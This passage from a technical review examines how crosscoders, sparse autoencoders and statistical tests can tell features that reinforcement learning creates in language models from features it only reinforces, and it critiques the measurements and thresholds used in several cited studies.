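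Here *W*<sub>dec,k</sub><sup>(i)</sup> is the direction of feature *k* in model *i*. Because the models share one activation per feature, a feature fires on a token for both models or for neither. If the trained model expresses it more strongly, the crosscoder can record this only by giving it a longer direction in that model. Researchers therefore compare the two lengths. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, use the normalized relative norm (NRN):

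$$\mathrm{NRN}_k = \frac{\lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},k}^{(T)} \rVert}{\lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},k}^{(B)} \rVert + \lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},k}^{(T)} \rVert}$$

Suppose a feature for line breaks has a direction of length 1 in both models. Its NRN is 0.5, and researchers would call it shared. If the direction for a step-checking feature has length 0.05 in the base model and 0.95 in the trained one, its NRN is 0.95, which suggests that only the trained model has the feature. With the lengths reversed, the NRN would be 0.05 and the feature would seem to belong only to the base model. Lengths of 0.3 in the base model and 0.9 in the trained one give an NRN of 0.75, which suggests that training reinforced an existing feature.

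The cutoffs depend on the formula used to compare the two lengths. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) divides the difference between the lengths by the larger one and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. It classifies features that score at least 0.9 as specific to the trained model. A feature whose base direction is one fifth as long as its trained direction scores 0.90 on this scale but 0.83 as an NRN.

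Even a correctly labeled "trained-only" feature may represent a direction that the model already had before training but did not use on the same texts. For example, reinforcement learning (RL) might lead the model to use an old step-checking direction in its own solutions. The crosscoder would then need one feature for the texts where both models use the direction, and a second, seemingly trained-only feature for the solutions, where only the trained model uses it.

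Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish these cases. They found signs of dormant directions when they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. In 109 pairs of one base-only and one chat-only feature, the two directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60 per cent of these pairs, the two features fired mainly in different contexts, so chat training seems to have moved some existing directions to new contexts.

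### How the sparsity penalty makes old features look new

The penalty can also produce trained-only labels that are simply wrong. Minder and colleagues describe two ways this happens.

They call the first "complete shrinkage". Suppose a feature contributes a vector of length *b* to the base model's activation on one token, and the crosscoder reconstructs it with length *c*. The relevant part of the loss is (*b* − *c*)² + λ*c*, which is smallest at *c* = *b* − λ/2, or at zero if *b* is less than λ/2. With λ = 2, every contribution shrinks by 1. If a feature contributes 3 in the trained model and 1 in the base model, the crosscoder reconstructs these as 2 and 0, and the feature's NRN rises from 0.75 to 1. Features that were weak before training are the most likely to disappear from the base model's reconstruction, so the penalty makes reinforced features look newly acquired.

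The other failure is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one shared feature into a base-only and a trained-only feature that fire on the same tokens. Suppose the activation is 2 and both directions have length 1. The penalty is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 for a shared feature and 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4 for two separate features. Both options rebuild the activations equally well, so the loss is no lower for the shared feature.

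To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues introduced latent scaling. They take a feature's direction in the trained model, *d*<sup>(T)</sup>, and find the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta^{(B)} = \underset{\beta}{\mathrm{argmin}} \sum_x \lVert \beta f(x)\, d^{(T)} - a^{(B)}(x) \rVert^2$$

Repeating the fit on the trained model gives the ratio ν = β<sup>(B)</sup>/β<sup>(T)</sup>. If the base model expresses the concept at full strength on 80 per cent of the tokens where the feature fires, and the trained model does so on all of them, ν is about 0.8 and the trained-only label is wrong. A ratio near zero supports the label. Fitting the direction to the base model's reconstruction error instead reveals shrinkage, because that error still contains the missing contribution. Fitting it to the reconstruction reveals decoupling.

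With the length penalty, the Gemma crosscoder had 3,176 features labelled chat-only, and 2,132 of them (67 per cent) had a ratio above 0.6. Minder and colleagues then trained a BatchTopK crosscoder, which replaces the penalty with a TopK rule applied across a whole batch. For *n* inputs, it keeps the *nk* largest feature activations, after weighting each by the combined length of its directions. Training no longer pushes weak directions to shrink, and splitting a shared feature takes up two of the *nk* places instead of one. This crosscoder had only 134 features labelled chat-only, and one of them failed the test.

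They also compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, with a version that had undergone prolonged RL. The penalty-based crosscoder found 59 features specific to the RL version, 58 of them false. The BatchTopK crosscoder found none. But the starting model had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, so RL may have had less to add than it would to an ordinary base model.

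BatchTopK can also miss new features. Minder and colleagues explain that a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so it is selected over a feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in only one model. When they selected features separately for each model, they found more chat-only features, but more of these came from decoupling.

The crosscoder's dictionary may miss some of the change. Minder and colleagues replaced parts of the chat model's activations and measured how much this changed its next-token predictions. Over full responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference between the models as the crosscoder's features did. Finding few trained-only features therefore does not show that training changed little.

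Direction length is an imperfect guide in other settings too. *fmxcoders*, a study of crosscoders trained across the layers of a single model, reports that the lengths were spread evenly across the layers even though only one or two layers drove each feature.

### Reserving features for each model

When a crosscoder finds features exclusive to one model, they can be difficult to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that such features tend to fire often and on several unrelated things.

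In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) therefore divided the dictionary before training. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder has one set of features for model A, another for model B and a third for both. A feature in A's set has a direction of exactly zero length in B and receives no training signal from B's reconstruction error, so training does not push it to become shared.

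They tested the design on synthetic activations made from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which were exclusive to one model. The design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary was small, but it usually produced more false positives. Every design learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, so stopping a crosscoder's training early could lead researchers to undercount new features.

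Reserving features for the trained model also means that researchers cannot count new ones directly. If they set aside 10 per cent of 8,192 features, the trained model will have 819 exclusive features whether training added hundreds of concepts or none. They need a separate test, such as latent scaling, to find out which of the 819 are absent from the base model.

In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) applied the design to RL. They compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained with RL to call external tools, using 36 crosscoders with reserved features and 12 without. Penalizing the reserved features made the reconstructed RL model worse at choosing tools, apparently because tool-related information moved into the shared features. If the reserved features had captured everything RL added, the penalty should mainly have removed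 redundant activity. The researchers conclude that the reserved set concentrates the strongest differences without containing all of them.

Shportko and colleagues then steered the RL model with one reserved feature, which raised its rate of correct tool calls by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts. With a standard crosscoder, the best gain was 70 points and took 33 features. The reserved feature activates on formatting around tool calls. In one example, the unsteered model asked what the user wanted, while the steered model made up a request and called a suitable tool to answer it. This counted as a correct call, so at least part of the gain may come from a greater readiness to call tools. Shportko and colleagues do not claim that the base model lacked the ability to call tools correctly, and they did not try to elicit it with better prompts.

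### Supervised and reinforcement learning on the same problems

Shi and colleagues wanted to know why RL on mathematics often improves a model's performance in other subjects while supervised fine-tuning often harms it. They trained two base models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, with each method on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. For RL, they used GRPO and rewarded correct final answers. For supervised fine-tuning, they trained the models to imitate complete solutions written by a larger model, with incorrect ones removed.

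Supervised training and RL both improved Qwen3-4B's performance at mathematics. Its MATH-500 score rose from 26.0 to 68.4 per cent with supervised training and to 77.0 per cent with RL. On SciQ, a set of science questions, supervised training lowered its score from 78.5 to 51.8 per cent, while RL raised it to 89.5 per cent.

Shi and colleagues trained separate crosscoders on middle-layer activations to compare each tuned model with its base. Most features had an NRN near 0.5 after both supervised training and RL. Supervised training produced a substantial number above 0.8, some close to 1, and also left some features that seemed to belong only to the base model. RL produced very few at either extreme. They present these results as histograms and do not state how many features were specific to each model.

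Two separate crosscoders cannot show whether a feature that arose in supervised training also arose in RL, because each has its own dictionary. Shi and colleagues therefore trained a crosscoder on all three models at once and gave each feature *k* a Model Attribution Score (MAS) for each model:

$$\mathrm{MAS}_k^{(i)} = \frac{\lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},k}^{(i)} \rVert_1}{\lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},k}^{(O)} \rVert_1 + \lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},k}^{(S)} \rVert_1 + \lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},k}^{(R)} \rVert_1}$$

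*O*, *S* and *R* stand for the original, supervised and RL models, and the double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute values of a direction's entries. The three scores add up to 1, so a feature that all three models share equally scores one third for each. Scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 would mark a feature as mostly specific to the RL model, while scores of 0, 0.5 and 0.5 would mean it appeared under both kinds of training. For both base models, many features scored highly for the supervised version and far fewer for the RL version. Pairwise crosscoders gave similar results in a further test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

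The models differed in learning rate as well as type of training. Shi and colleagues used a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for supervised training, fifty times the 1 × 10⁻⁶ they used for RL. The supervised models may therefore have moved much further from the base, which alone could have produced more model-specific features. Comparing supervised and RL checkpoints equally far from the base would help to separate the effect of distance from that of training type. The choice of text may also have favoured supervised features. Half of the 400 million tokens used to train each crosscoder came from reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, which probably resembles the teacher's solutions more than the RL model's own. Features that fire mainly on the RL model's style of solution would therefore have had fewer training examples.

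The sparsity artifacts could also have affected these results, because Shi and colleagues used the length penalty with λ = 2 and report no latent scaling. Both artifacts make too many features look model-specific, so correcting them would probably leave even fewer features specific to the RL model. The large number found for supervised training is less reliable. In the three chat-tuned models that Minder and colleagues tested, a penalty-based crosscoder wrongly labelled 50 to 67 per cent of its "chat-only" features. If supervised training changes the strength of more features than RL does, shrinkage would create more false labels for supervised training and exaggerate the contrast. Repeating the three-way comparison with BatchTopK and latent scaling would show how much of the contrast remains.

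### Features during and after training

To track features during training, Shi and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 0.2 epochs and trained a separate crosscoder to compare each one with the base model. They listed the 50 features with the highest NRN at each checkpoint. In supervised training, many features stayed on the list from early on. In RL, consecutive lists shared almost no features until near the end. They conclude that the features that matter stabilise early in supervised training but keep changing in RL.

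This comparison is hard to interpret because, as they explain elsewhere, separately trained crosscoders number their features differently. The supervised lists overlap far more than expected by chance, since two random lists of 50 from a dictionary of 30,000 features would share 0.08 features on average. Some of the numbering must therefore have carried over, perhaps because the crosscoders started from the same initial weights. The RL lists could still change even if the model barely did. Few RL features have an extreme NRN, so small differences may separate the top 50 from hundreds of others, and retraining the crosscoder could reorder them.

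Shi and colleagues also looked for features behind the improvement on subjects other than mathematics. On each of five question sets, they selected the questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right. They measured how much more active each feature was at the last token in the RL model than in the base model, and kept features whose increase was more than 20 per cent of the largest increase on that set. In Qwen3-4B, 50 features met this threshold on all five sets, and in Qwen2.5-7B, 16 did. These counts cover features whose activity grew, so they do not show how many features RL created.

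They then set these features to zero in the RL model, or to a high value of 3.0 in the base model. They repeated the test on LogiQA and PIQA, two question sets they had not used to choose the features. The table gives the change in accuracy on the selected questions, in percentage points.

| Question set | Qwen3-4B: zeroed in RL model | Qwen3-4B: raised in base model | Qwen2.5-7B: zeroed in RL model | Qwen2.5-7B: raised in base model |
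|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −46.2 | +36.3 | −21.9 | +12.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | −43.9 | +36.0 | −24.4 | +24.4 |
| HeadQA | −21.2 | +21.2 | −23.8 | +14.3 |
| SciQ | −14.0 | +38.0 | −44.4 | +55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | −33.3 | +33.3 | −20.0 | +40.0 |
| LogiQA | −24.5 | +23.3 | −24.0 | +24.0 |
| PIQA | −17.6 | +28.2 | −11.8 | +32.9 |

These results are limited by how the questions were selected. The RL model had answered all of them correctly and the base model had answered all of them incorrectly, so the RL model's score could only fall and the base model's could only rise. A disturbance that made either model guess would change its score in the same direction. PIQA has two options per question, so random guessing would raise the base model's score on these questions by about 50 points, more than raising the features did. The gain of 55.6 points on SciQ, which has four options, is harder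 to explain by guessing. Shi and colleagues don't report a comparison with randomly chosen features, so it is unclear how much of each change is specific to the features they found.

They interpret the gains in the base model as evidence that it already had the necessary knowledge and machinery but did not normally activate them. If so, these features were dormant or reinforced.

### From two endpoints to many checkpoints

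Comparing only the base and final models would miss a feature that appeared at step 100 and disappeared by step 400. It also would not show whether a lasting feature arose before or after accuracy improved. Researchers can instead train a crosscoder on several checkpoints, with one decoder for each. Each feature then keeps the same index throughout the run while its decoder direction can change, and researchers can plot the length of that direction over time.

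*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) and *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) used crosscoders in this way to study pretraining. *Crosscoding Through Time* also estimates how much each feature contributes to the model's preference for a correct answer, since a feature with a long direction may have little effect on the output. No one appears to have published a crosscoder trained jointly on many checkpoints of an RL run yet. The five pairwise crosscoders of Shi and colleagues come closest, and joint training would solve their numbering problem.

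The sparsity artifacts would matter more in such a study, because they could change when a feature seems to appear. Suppose a feature's true strength at five checkpoints is 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. With λ = 2, the shrinkage described above turns these values into 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, so a feature that was present from the start seems to emerge at the third checkpoint. BatchTopK avoids this shrinkage, but its bias towards shared features could grow with the number of checkpoints. It could then miss features that appear late, as a pooled SAE can.

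## Measuring a feature's activity and what "near zero" means

To plot a feature against training steps, researchers must reduce its activations at each checkpoint to a single number. They can do this in several ways, and a feature can be near zero by one measure but clearly active by another.

### Firing rate, mean activation and drift

The firing rate is the share of examples on which a feature's activation is above zero. The mean activation also takes account of how strongly the feature fires. Du and colleagues define it for feature *f* at checkpoint *t* as

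$$\bar{a}_f(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_{i,f}^{(t)}$$

Here *z* is the feature's activation on example *i*, and *N* is the number of examples. Examples on which the feature does not fire count as zeros, so the mean activation equals the firing rate multiplied by the average strength when the feature fires. A step-checking feature that fires at 5.0 on 1 per cent of examples has a mean activation of 0.05, as does a feature that fires at 0.1 on half of them. A rare but strong feature can therefore look negligible on a plot of means, and researchers also need the firing rate to distinguish it from a frequent but weak one.

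Drift is the change in mean activation from the base model to the final checkpoint *T*:

$$\Delta_f = \bar{a}_f(T) - \bar{a}_f(0)$$

Drift does not distinguish new features from reinforced ones, because a feature that grows from 0 to 0.5 has the same drift as one that grows from 2.0 to 2.5. It also misses a feature that rises in the middle of training and then falls back. In one run on hard mathematics problems, a feature for arithmetic operators had a drift of +0.47, one of the largest increases Du and colleagues report. Determining whether that feature was new would also require its mean activation at step 0.

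Drift also has no natural scale. When the same researchers compared layers using a separate SAE for each, the largest drift at layer 27 was only 0.060. A change of 0.05 may therefore be large in one dictionary and trivial in another, so "near zero" is meaningful only relative to other values from the same dictionary.

Some measures have a threshold built in. Du and colleagues use a strong-fire rate, the share of generated tokens on which a feature's activation exceeds 0.5. A feature that fired at 0.4 on every token would have a strong-fire rate of zero. Stecher and colleagues count a feature as alive at much weaker levels of activity. They found that about a third of the long-lived features in their two Pythia models were already weakly active at step 0. Much of what looks like a birth on a plot may therefore be growth from weak activity, although the weights at step 0 were still random.

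### ReasonScore

These measures treat all text alike. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) introduced ReasonScore in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* to find features involved in reasoning. The score compares a feature's activity around certain words with its activity elsewhere. The team had noticed that reasoning models often write words such as "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively", and suspected that these words mark moments of doubt, reflection or exploration.

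They built their word list from a public dataset that pairs standard solutions with solutions to the same problems by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. They ranked words by how much more often DeepSeek-R1 used them, kept those with the largest differences, and removed words that are very common in books. They chose ten of the remaining words based on linguistic research into how people reason aloud and on their own reading of the model's solutions. The list reflects one model's vocabulary and some human judgement.

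The score for feature *i* is

$$\mathrm{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu(i, D_R)}{\sum_j \mu(j, D_R)}\, H_i^{\alpha} \;-\; \frac{\mu(i, D_{\neg R})}{\sum_j \mu(j, D_{\neg R})}$$

*D*<sub>R</sub> contains the activations around reasoning words, from two tokens before each word to three tokens after it, and *D*<sub>¬R</sub> contains all the others. *μ* is the feature's mean activation on a set. Each fraction is the feature's share of the dictionary's total activity on one of the two sets.

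*H*<sub>i</sub> is an entropy, which measures how evenly the feature's activity is spread over the words in the list *R*:

$$H_i = -\frac{1}{\log |R|}\sum_{r \in R} p_i(r)\log p_i(r)$$

The value *p*<sub>i</sub>(*r*) is the feature's mean activation around word *r* divided by the sum of its means for all ten words. A feature that responds equally to all ten words has an entropy of 1. One that responds equally to only two words has an entropy of log 2 / log 10 = 0.30, and one that responds to a single word has an entropy of 0. The exponent α sets how heavily the score penalises narrow features. Galichin and colleagues used 0.7, which turns 0.30 into 0.43. With any positive exponent, a feature that fires around only one word on the list cannot score above zero, however strongly it fires.

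They tested the score on DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a smaller model that DeepSeek trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Their SAE had 65,536 features and explained 84.2 per cent of the variance at layer 19. They read the passages on which each of the 200 highest-scoring features fired, and judged that 46 of the features clearly matched uncertainty, exploration or reflection. Steering with one of these 46 raised the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, from 53.3 to 66.7 per cent, a gain of four problems.

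This supports using ReasonScore to find candidates for closer inspection, even though fewer than a quarter of the 200 passed the manual check. It does not validate the score as a measure of change, because the test ranked features within one finished model on a fixed body of text. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* uses the score to follow features through 29 checkpoints of a different model, but does not state its word list or exponent. Both could affect which features seem to emerge, and Galichin and colleagues say that the exponent and window size need further testing.

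### An active feature can have a score of zero

Because ReasonScore is a difference between two shares, it can be zero when both shares are well above zero. Suppose a feature has a 0.010 per cent share of the activity around reasoning words, an entropy of 0.8, and a 0.008 per cent share elsewhere. With an exponent of 1, its score is

$$0.010\% \times 0.8 - 0.008\% = 0$$

The sample-difficulty study used a dictionary of 24,576 features, so the average feature's share is 0.004 per cent. This feature is therefore about two and a half times as active as average around reasoning words, and twice as active as average elsewhere.

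If the feature's share elsewhere halves to 0.004 per cent during training, its score rises from zero to 0.004 per cent. The feature then seems to emerge on a plot, although its activity around reasoning words has not changed.

A feature's share can change even when its own activity doesn't, because each share is a fraction of the dictionary's total activity. If other features grow and double that total on ordinary words, an unchanged feature's share there halves. A few fast-growing features for line breaks or mathematical notation could shift the scores of many others in this way.

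The sample-difficulty study argues that its 13 emerging features were not "appreciably active" at the early checkpoints. Its evidence is that their ReasonScores started near zero, but a feature would also score near zero if its activity on both kinds of text was equal after the entropy penalty. Plotting the two shares separately, alongside each feature's firing rate and unnormalised mean activation, would show which features were inactive and which were active on both kinds of text.

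### A small rise can cross the TopK cut

In a TopK SAE, a feature just below the top-k cutoff looks the same as one with no activity, so a small increase can make an existing feature look newly acquired.

Suppose *k* is 32, the 32nd largest value averages 2.0, and a feature's value before the cut averages 1.7. The gap between the two varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the gap is normally distributed, the feature makes the top 32 on about 2 per cent of tokens. Training then raises the feature's average value before the cut to 2.3, and it makes the top 32 on about 98 per cent of tokens. The value before the cut has risen by 35 per cent, but the firing rate has risen more than fortyfold and the mean activation has gone from about 0.05 to more than 2.

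This is still possible when the curve is gradual, because the feature would cross the threshold on a few more tokens at each checkpoint and its firing rate would climb smoothly from near zero.

Du and colleagues' results suggest that such crossings are common. They compared the set of active features at each checkpoint with the base model's set, dividing the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one. This overlap fell from 1.0 to 0.716 over the run, although only about ten features drifted substantially. Because the number of active features is fixed at 32, any feature that becomes active on a prompt pushes another out. Some of the turnover therefore probably comes from small changes in features near the cutoff.

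The encoder computes a value for every feature before it applies the TopK rule, so researchers can save those values and each token's cutoff with little extra work. If a feature's early values lie just under the cutoff, it was already close to active. If they are no higher on the tokens where the feature later fires than on unrelated tokens, the near-zero reading is much more convincing. This comparison matters because feature directions overlap, so another feature's activity can raise a value even when the concept is absent.

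### Activity can rise because the text has changed

If researchers measure each checkpoint on its own solutions, they measure the text and the model together.

Suppose a step-checking feature always fires at 2.0 on words that check an earlier step, in both the base model and the trained one. Such words make up 1 per cent of the base model's text and 5 per cent of the trained model's. To separate the two influences, researchers can run both models on both sets of solutions. The feature's mean activation would be:

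| Model | On the base model's solutions | On the trained model's solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Trained model | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Measured on each model's own solutions, the feature's activity rises fivefold, from 0.02 to 0.10. But the values within each column are equal, so the models respond to the same text in the same way. If training had created the feature, the base model would show little activity in either column.

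Running the base model on the trained model's solutions is a fair way to test how the base model responds to them internally, because a language model computes the same activations for a sequence of tokens whether it wrote the sequence or received it as input. The test shows what the base model would have represented if it had written the solutions itself, but not how likely it was to write them.

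Changes in response length have a similar effect. If responses shrink from 511 tokens to 46, as in the run on a single geometry problem, a closing answer phrase of 10 tokens goes from 2 to 22 per cent of the text. A feature for that phrase would become eleven times as frequent even if the model represented the phrase the same way as before.

ReasonScore is less sensitive to simple changes in word counts, because it averages activity separately around reasoning words and elsewhere. But the contexts of those words can change. A model may at first write "however" to contrast two facts and later write it to question its own calculation. A feature for self-correction would then score higher on the later text, even if both checkpoints would respond identically to any given sentence.

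Galichin and colleagues provide evidence of how much the choice of text matters. They used stage-wise model diffing, starting with an SAE trained on the base version of Llama with ordinary web text. At each stage they counted how many of the 46 reasoning features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to some direction in the SAE's dictionary. After they switched to the reasoning model but kept the ordinary text, they found none, even though the features had originally come from that model. An auditor who looked only at this dictionary would have concluded that the reasoning model lacked them.

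With reasoning text, the base model's dictionary had 4 per cent of the features. The reasoning model's had 60 per cent if the text was changed first and 51 per cent if the model was. Galichin and colleagues conclude that most of the features emerge only after training for reasoning. Both dictionaries used reasoning text, so the gap between 4 and 51 per cent is evidence that the model changed. But even the final dictionaries lacked at least 40 per cent of the features known to be there, so failing this test is weak evidence that a particular feature is absent. A feature would also count as missing if its direction had turned by more than about 46 degrees.

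Studies of pretraining usually measure every checkpoint on the same text. *Feature Lottery?* (2026), for example, identifies a feature by its activations on a fixed evaluation set. The table shows what the main tracking studies measured and which text they used.

| Study | Measure of activity | Text at each checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Mean activation, firing rate and drift | The same prompts, at the last token |
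| Stecher and colleagues | Share of tokens on which the feature fires | The same 20,000 tokens |
| *Feature Lottery?* | Activations on individual examples | The same evaluation set |
| *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* | ReasonScore | Not stated |

The sample-difficulty study says its activations come from "reasoning trajectories", which suggests solutions written by a model. It does not state which model wrote them or whether every checkpoint processed the same ones. If different checkpoints processed different trajectories, some of the rise in the emerging features' activity could come from differences in the text.

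Measuring at the last token of the prompt avoids this problem but can miss features that fire in the middle of a solution. Du and colleagues measure activity during a solution on text the models generated, which has the same problem. They report that a group of arithmetic features stays active while the trained model writes but fades in the base model. Showing that the difference comes from the models and not from the text they wrote would require running both models on the same solutions.

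### What the SAE fails to reconstruct

All the measures above use only what the SAE reconstructs, so their curves will miss any part of a model's representation of step-checking that lies in the reconstruction error.

Researchers usually report the size of the error as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

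Here *x̄* is the average activation vector. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than always predicting *x̄*. The SAE that Galichin and colleagues used has an FVU of 0.158. The SAE from Du and colleagues has an FVU above 0.5, which rises by 1.8 percentage points over the run.

Even that small rise in error could come from several new features. If a new direction appears on 1 per cent of vectors and accounts for a quarter of the variance on each, it accounts for roughly 0.25 per cent of the total variance. About seven such directions could therefore produce the extra 1.8 percentage points of error, though the rise may well have other causes.

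Claims of emergence are at greater risk when an SAE's reconstruction error is high early in training and low at the end. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found an extreme case when it studied one Pythia model's unembedding matrix, which converts the model's final vector into scores for the next token, at different points in pretraining. An SAE trained on the final version of the matrix could reconstruct that version but not early ones.

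These results concern weights over all of pretraining, not activations during a short reinforcement learning run, which changes a model far less. Still, the sample-difficulty study also used an SAE trained on the final checkpoint, and it does not report the SAE's reconstruction error at earlier checkpoints. Its near-zero readings would be more credible if that error stayed about the same across checkpoints.

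Reconstruction error averaged over all tokens can hide large errors on a few, so the error is most informative on tokens where the feature fires at the end of training. Researchers can also look for the feature directly in the early model with latent scaling, which finds the multiple of the feature's final direction that best fits the early activations on those tokens. This method uses the whole activation vector, so it can detect activity that the TopK rule set to zero or that the SAE failed to reconstruct. If the multiple is near zero, the early model hardly used that direction on those tokens.

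The early model might still have represented the same thing in a different direction. Researchers can test for this by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the early checkpoint's activations to predict where the final feature fires. If the probe fails, the early model probably did not represent the feature in any simple form. Success is harder to interpret, because a probe could predict a feature for line breaks just by detecting the line-break token.

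### Measurements that would support "near zero"

To show that a feature was close to inactive at the start of training, researchers would need to combine several measurements:

- The firing rate and mean activation at every checkpoint, on the same text. This text should include solutions by both the base and the trained model.
- The same two quantities around reasoning words and elsewhere, if the claim rests on ReasonScore.
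- The feature's values before the TopK cut, compared with the cut itself and with values on unrelated tokens.
- The reconstruction error at each checkpoint, both overall and on the tokens where the feature later fires.
- The strength of the feature's final direction in the early activations, with a probe to look for other directions.

The series of checkpoints should begin with the base model. In the sample-difficulty study, it starts at step 2, after the first updates. In the main run of Du and colleagues, about 86 per cent of the total growth in amplified features occurred before step 50, the first checkpoint after the base model. Researchers who want to see how a feature begins therefore need several checkpoints from the first few dozen steps.

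Showing that a feature's activity is near zero also requires enough text. If a feature fires on none of 20,000 tokens, its true firing rate could be as high as about 0.015 per cent, using a 95 per cent confidence limit and treating the tokens as independent. That is about one firing in every 22 solutions, if each solution is 300 tokens long. Reinforcement learning could amplify a behaviour that rare, since a model writes thousands of solutions during training. Ruling out a rate above one firing in every 1,000 solutions would take about 900,000 tokens without any firings.

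## Statistical tests that separate new features from reinforced ones

Measurements of feature activity always contain some noise, because researchers can run only a limited number of prompts and checkpoints. By chance, an inactive feature may look slightly active or a weakly active one may look inactive. A rule for telling new features from reinforced ones has to account for this noise and for the number of features tested, since a few out of many thousands will look new by chance.

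### Definitions that researchers can test

Let *E* be a feature's true activity early in training and *L* its true activity late in training, each averaged over all the prompts that researchers might have drawn. Researchers choose a small number δ and treat activity between −δ and δ as near zero. The two kinds of feature are then

$$\text{new:}\quad -\delta < E < \delta \ \text{ and }\ L > \delta$$

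$$\text{reinforced:}\quad E > \delta \ \text{ and }\ L > E$$

A feature whose activity rises but stays inside the band is neither new nor reinforced. Under these definitions, a feature whose activity went from 0.9δ to 1.1δ would count as new although it hardly changed, so researchers should also set a minimum rise, for example by requiring late activity of at least 5δ.

The lower limit of the band needs testing only for scores that can be negative, such as ReasonScore, because firing rates and mean activations cannot fall below zero.

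The result depends heavily on the choice of δ. In *Equivalence Tests*, a guide for psychologists, Lakens (2017) recommends fixing the limits in advance, based on the smallest effect worth caring about. For features, the smallest effect that matters depends on the claim. To argue that reinforcement learning had nothing to amplify, researchers must set δ below any firing rate that training could amplify, perhaps one solution in 1,000. If they only want to separate very large growth from moderate growth, they could set δ at 5 per cent of the late activity, so that a feature counts as new if it grew at least twentyfold.

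Some researchers derive the band from statistical power, the chance that a test detects a real effect. *The organizational principles of de-differentiated topographic maps in somatosensory cortex*, a neuroscience study, used the effect size that a test would detect 33 per cent of the time. A band set this way narrows as the sample grows, so the range counted as "near zero" would vary between studies of features.

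### Showing that early activity is near zero

An ordinary significance test assumes that the true value is zero and checks whether the data are surprising under that assumption. If they are not, the result is "not significant", which can happen because the feature is inactive or because the sample is small or noisy. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* calls reading such a result as "no effect" a fundamental misinterpretation, and adds that standard tests can never show that a difference is exactly zero. They can show that it is too small to matter.

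An equivalence test does this by reversing the starting assumption. It assumes that the feature's activity lies outside the band and requires the data to overturn that. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests. If *m* is the measured early activity and SE its standard error, researchers calculate

$$t_{\mathrm{lower}} = \frac{m + \delta}{\mathrm{SE}}, \qquad t_{\mathrm{upper}} = \frac{\delta - m}{\mathrm{SE}}$$

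With a large sample and a 5 per cent error rate, the lower and upper test statistics must both exceed 1.645 to rule out activity below −δ and above δ, respectively. *Combining difference and equivalence test results in spatial maps* describes an equivalent check, in which the 90 per cent confidence interval must lie entirely between −δ and δ.

The table applies this to four invented features with δ = 0.05. The brackets give 90 per cent intervals.

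| Feature | Early score | Late score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.010 (0.002 to 0.018) | 0.40 (0.35 to 0.45) | New |
| B | 0.040 (−0.009 to 0.089) | 0.40 (0.35 to 0.45) | Undecided |
| C | 0.200 (0.151 to 0.249) | 0.40 (0.35 to 0.45) | Reinforced |
| D | 0.010 (0.002 to 0.018) | 0.040 (0.032 to 0.048) | Near zero throughout |

An ordinary test of whether the early score differs from zero would wrongly label A as reinforced and B as new. A's early score is twice its standard error, so it is significant (p = 0.046), but it is tiny and precisely measured. B's early score is not significant (p = 0.18), but only because it is poorly measured. B may have started at 0.08 and grown fivefold, which would make it a reinforced feature. B should therefore be classed as undecided, and a study that sorts every feature into either "new" or "reinforced" will be wrong about many features like B.

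The width of the band can determine whether a result passes. *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment* reports two experiments with non-significant differences, each tested against a band of ±0.20 standard deviations. One estimate, 0.015, passed with a p-value of 0.003. The other, −0.102, narrowly failed with a p-value of 0.051 and remained inconclusive. Neither would have passed with a band of ±0.10, and both would have passed with ±0.25.

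Researchers call a feature new only if it passes both early tests and a one-sided test that its late activity exceeds δ. Because it must pass all three tests, its overall p-value is the largest of their p-values.

### The published criteria

No reinforcement learning study discussed so far reports an equivalence test. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* comes closest, describing the ReasonScores of its 13 emerging features as "statistically indistinguishable from zero" in the first few checkpoints and significantly positive by the end of training. Its plots show the mean score over the first five of the 29 checkpoints (steps 2 to 10) and the last five (steps 50 to 58). The paper does not name the test it used, mention a correction for testing many features, or report a second training run with another seed.

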